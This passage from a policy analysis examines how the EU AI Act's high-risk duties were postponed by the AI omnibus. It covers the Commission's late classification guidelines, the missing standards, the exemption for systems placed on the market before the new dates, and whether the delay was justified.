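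EDRi considers this a serious loss for public scrutiny, and it has the better argument about leaving out the provider's reasons for claiming the exemption. The provider must write those reasons down anyway, so omitting a short summary from the register saves very little work. Authorities can still obtain the full assessment on request, but the Act gives applicants, journalists and researchers no equivalent right.

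## The late guidelines and the postponed dates

In his 2025 slides for NASK, Gross wrote that the high-risk rules would apply from 2 August 2026 to high-risk systems in general, which in practice meant the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to AI embedded in regulated products. Lawmakers have since postponed both dates.

Gross's timeline leaves out 2 February 2026, the date by which Article 6(5) of the Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on high-risk classification, with practical examples. That deadline mattered to any company unsure whether its AI system was high-risk. In the slides, Gross mentions guidelines only in general terms, as one of the priorities for implementing the Act. He lists two sets as already published, one on the definition of an AI system and one on the banned practices.

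The classification guidelines were due in February 2026, six months before the first high-risk duties, so that companies could find out whether the duties covered them before paying to comply. A firm selling software that sorts job applications into folders, for instance, could have compared its product with the Commission's examples. If the product was exempt, the firm could have written up its reasons and stopped there. If not, it would have had until August to test the software, document it and carry out the conformity assessment. Six months is short for that work, but it made sense to schedule the guidelines first.

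### How the guidelines fell behind

The Commission began by asking companies and others where they needed clarification. That consultation ran from 6 June to 18 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. Mondaq's *Stakeholder input will influence guidelines for AI Act implementation* (2025), written for drug and device companies, gave February 2026 as the expected date for the guidelines, in time for the August duties.

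The Commission missed the deadline. A spokesperson told the news site Euractiv that the draft was on a "revised timeline" so that the Commission could consider as much feedback as possible, according to Duball (2026), in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. The draft came out on 19 May 2026, three and a half months late. Under the original calendar, companies would have had 75 days from that date to read it, classify their systems and comply.

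The Commission invited comments until 23 June, then extended the deadline to 23 July. Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance software vendor, reports that the Commission has promised to adopt the final text by the end of 2026. The Commission's information page, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), still describes a draft awaiting formal adoption, and there was no clear sign of a final version by early December.

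If the Commission keeps that promise, providers of listed systems will have about eleven months between the final guidelines and the new starting date, nearly twice as long as the original law gave them. But the omnibus left Article 6(5) unchanged, so the only legal deadline for the guidelines is still the one the Commission missed. The final guidelines must fit the new definition of a safety component, which lawmakers adopted after the draft came out.

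### What the guidelines are worth in law

The guidelines will not bind anyone outside the Commission, even once it adopts them. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. A case would typically reach that court when a company challenges an authority's decision in a national court, which then asks the Court of Justice what Article 6 means. The first duties start in December 2027, so a judgment before 2029 seems unlikely.

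Until then the guidelines will probably settle most disputes in practice. Addleshaw Goddard expects national market surveillance authorities to follow them. Secure Privacy advises that a company whose classification contradicts them should keep a file explaining why. The AI Office now supervises some AI systems, so the institution that wrote the guidelines will also enforce the law for those systems.

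A company that relies on one of the Commission's examples is safer than one that departs from them. If its product closely matches an example of exempt software, an authority would find it awkward to fine the company for following the Commission's guidance. The Court could still decide that the example was wrong, and the company would then have to bring the product into compliance.

### The missing standards

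Guidelines help a company decide whether its system is high-risk. If it is, the company also looks to technical standards for how to comply, because the Act states many requirements as goals. For instance, the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but a provider of exam-scoring software needs to know how to measure accuracy and what result is good enough. Standards are voluntary, so a provider can work this out for itself, but it then has to persuade an authority that its method was adequate.

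In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write the standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. In October 2026 they published one standard, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems, while the rest were still under development.

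In slides from about the time of the first deadline, Gross explained that the European bodies should work on the principle of "international first", building on existing international standards as long as these fit the Act's objectives and cover the same risks. That condition may have slowed the work, because a standard that helps a company manage risks to its own business isn't enough for a law meant to protect people such as job applicants.

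### From conditional dates to fixed ones

The Commission proposed the AI omnibus on 19 November 2025, as part of a wider package on digital rules. The proposal tied the start of the high-risk duties to the readiness of standards and guidance. The duties would have applied to listed uses six months after the Commission formally decided that enough support was available, and to AI in regulated products twelve months after that decision. Without a decision in time, they would have applied anyway on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

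This made some sense because it would have restored the idea that companies get help before they have to comply. But it would also have left them unable to plan. A bank buying credit-scoring software in early 2026 would not have known whether the rules would start in early 2027 or at the end of that year, and the Commission would have decided. In comments collected by the Council of the European Union, Ireland called fixed, predictable extensions essential for legal certainty.

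Lawmakers dropped the condition and kept only the two latest dates. Both dates appear in the regulation published by the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union.

| Rules | Gross's 2025 timeline | Adopted omnibus | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in the listed uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

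Parliament adopted its position on the change on 16 June 2026, and the Council approved the text on 29 June. It entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), six days before the original duties would have begun. Companies had known of a provisional deal since the spring, but a careful provider still had to prepare for August until the institutions finished adopting it.

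The dates for other duties did not change. Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks welcomed the extra time for high-risk systems. From August 2026, however, banks still had to tell customers when they were dealing with a chatbot.

Because the dates are fixed, the duties will begin in December 2027 even if most of the standards are still missing. In the recitals, lawmakers say only that the Commission should have the supporting measures ready "in due time", but the omnibus does set deadlines for some of them. By 1 August 2027 the Commission must explain how manufacturers can combine the Act's requirements with those of existing product law, which gives them a year to prepare. Its guidance on monitoring systems after sale is due on 2 September 2027, only three months before the duties begin for listed uses. If that guidance is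 as late as the classification guidelines were, providers will have to comply before it is published.

### One recruitment program, two launch dates

The new start date for the high-risk duties also determines which existing products are exempt from them. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system on the market before that date only if its design changes significantly on or after that date.

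A program that ranks job applicants, for example, is a listed use and not exempt. If the provider sells the first copy to a private employer in November 2027, it does not have to carry out a conformity assessment or affix a CE marking. It can keep selling the same model in 2028 and later, including to new customers, because according to the recitals only the date of the first unit counts. Employers who use the program don't have the Act's deployer duties either. The Act's bans, data protection law and anti-discrimination law still apply to the program.

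Now suppose the provider finishes the same program a few weeks later and sells the first copy in January 2028. The program must meet every high-risk requirement before that sale, and its customers have deployer duties from the start. An employer shopping in March 2028 could find two programs that rank applicants equally well, with only one of them assessed and documented under the Act.

The first program keeps its advantage until its provider changes the design significantly. Replacing the model that ranks the applicants would probably count as a significant change, but correcting a spelling mistake on a menu would not. Retraining the same model on newer applications is harder to judge. In the preamble to the original Act, lawmakers equate a significant change with a "substantial modification", which includes a change that the provider did not plan for in its initial conformity assessment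 and that affects compliance. A program from November 2027 never had such an assessment, so there is nothing to compare the change with. Lawmakers also wrote in the omnibus that the exception lasts as long as the design "remains unchanged", but then that a significant change ends it. Software providers release updates constantly, so how long the exception lasts will depend largely on how authorities treat the smaller ones.

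Public authorities face a stricter rule. If the provider intends the program for use by a town council, both must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design never changes. A program used only by private employers has no such deadline. The European Commission gives a separate date, 31 December 2030, for AI in certain large EU information systems that was on the market before August 2027.

This makes the postponement more serious than a sixteen-month delay. A recruitment program first sold in 2027 would have had to comply under the old timetable, but may never have to under the new one. Providers also have a reason to rush unfinished versions onto the market before December 2027, although they could not then change the design much without having to comply. Customers may limit this by asking for an assessed product, and large employers probably will.

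### Was the delay justified?

The Commission opposed a delay until shortly before it proposed one. According to Duball, more than 110 European businesses had lobbied for a two-year pause, largely because they lacked guidance and standards. In July 2025 Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters that there would be "no pause". Four months later the Commission proposed the omnibus. The standards bodies missed their second deadline in those four months, which explains part of the change, but they had already missed the first when Regnier spoke.

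None of this shows what Gross thought about a delay. He was open to "targeted changes" in May 2025, which could include a delay, but that is not the same as calling for one. The best-documented argument for a delay from a Commission official comes from Renate Nikolay, a deputy director-general in the digital department. She told a parliamentary committee in January 2026 that the omnibus would provide legal certainty by giving "a bit more time" for guidelines, specifications or standards.

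The argument from cost is that a firm without standards has to devise its own way of complying and may have to redo the work when the standards arrive. A large bank can afford this, but a company with ten employees might withdraw its product. The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union add in the omnibus recitals that member states were late in setting up their authorities and conformity assessment arrangements. For some products, this is the most convincing reason for the delay. The maker of a surgical robot may need an outside body to assess its AI. If member states have designated too few of these bodies, the maker can't lawfully sell the robot, however well it has prepared.

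That reason hardly applies to recruitment software, whose providers assess their own systems. Their case for a delay depends on the missing standards and guidelines, and the Commission was responsible for the guidelines. It missed its deadline, and the lack of guidance then became one of the grounds for postponing everyone else's deadlines. The companies' difficulty is still real, but postponing rules partly because the Commission was late sets a poor precedent.

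The delay mainly harms the people these systems assess. An applicant whom a ranking program rejects in early 2027 can still rely on data protection and anti-discrimination law, but she has to suspect that something went wrong and then prove it, usually without seeing how the program works. The high-risk rules would have required the provider to check its data for bias and design the program for human oversight before selling it, but the delay means that providers of new programs have no such duty under the Act for sixteen months.

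The delay is also unfair to firms that prepared for the original date. A provider that had paid for testing and documentation by the summer of 2026 now competes with one that waited and can sell an unassessed program for another year or more. The provider that prepared may win some customers with its documentation and will have less work to do in 2027. But it has still learned that waiting was cheaper, so it may wait when the next deadline approaches.

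On balance, some delay was reasonable, though the case is clearer for AI in regulated products than for listed uses. Combining the delay with an open-ended exception for older systems is harder to defend. A final compliance date for private employers, like the one for public authorities, would have given providers the extra time without indefinitely exempting programs first sold in 2027.
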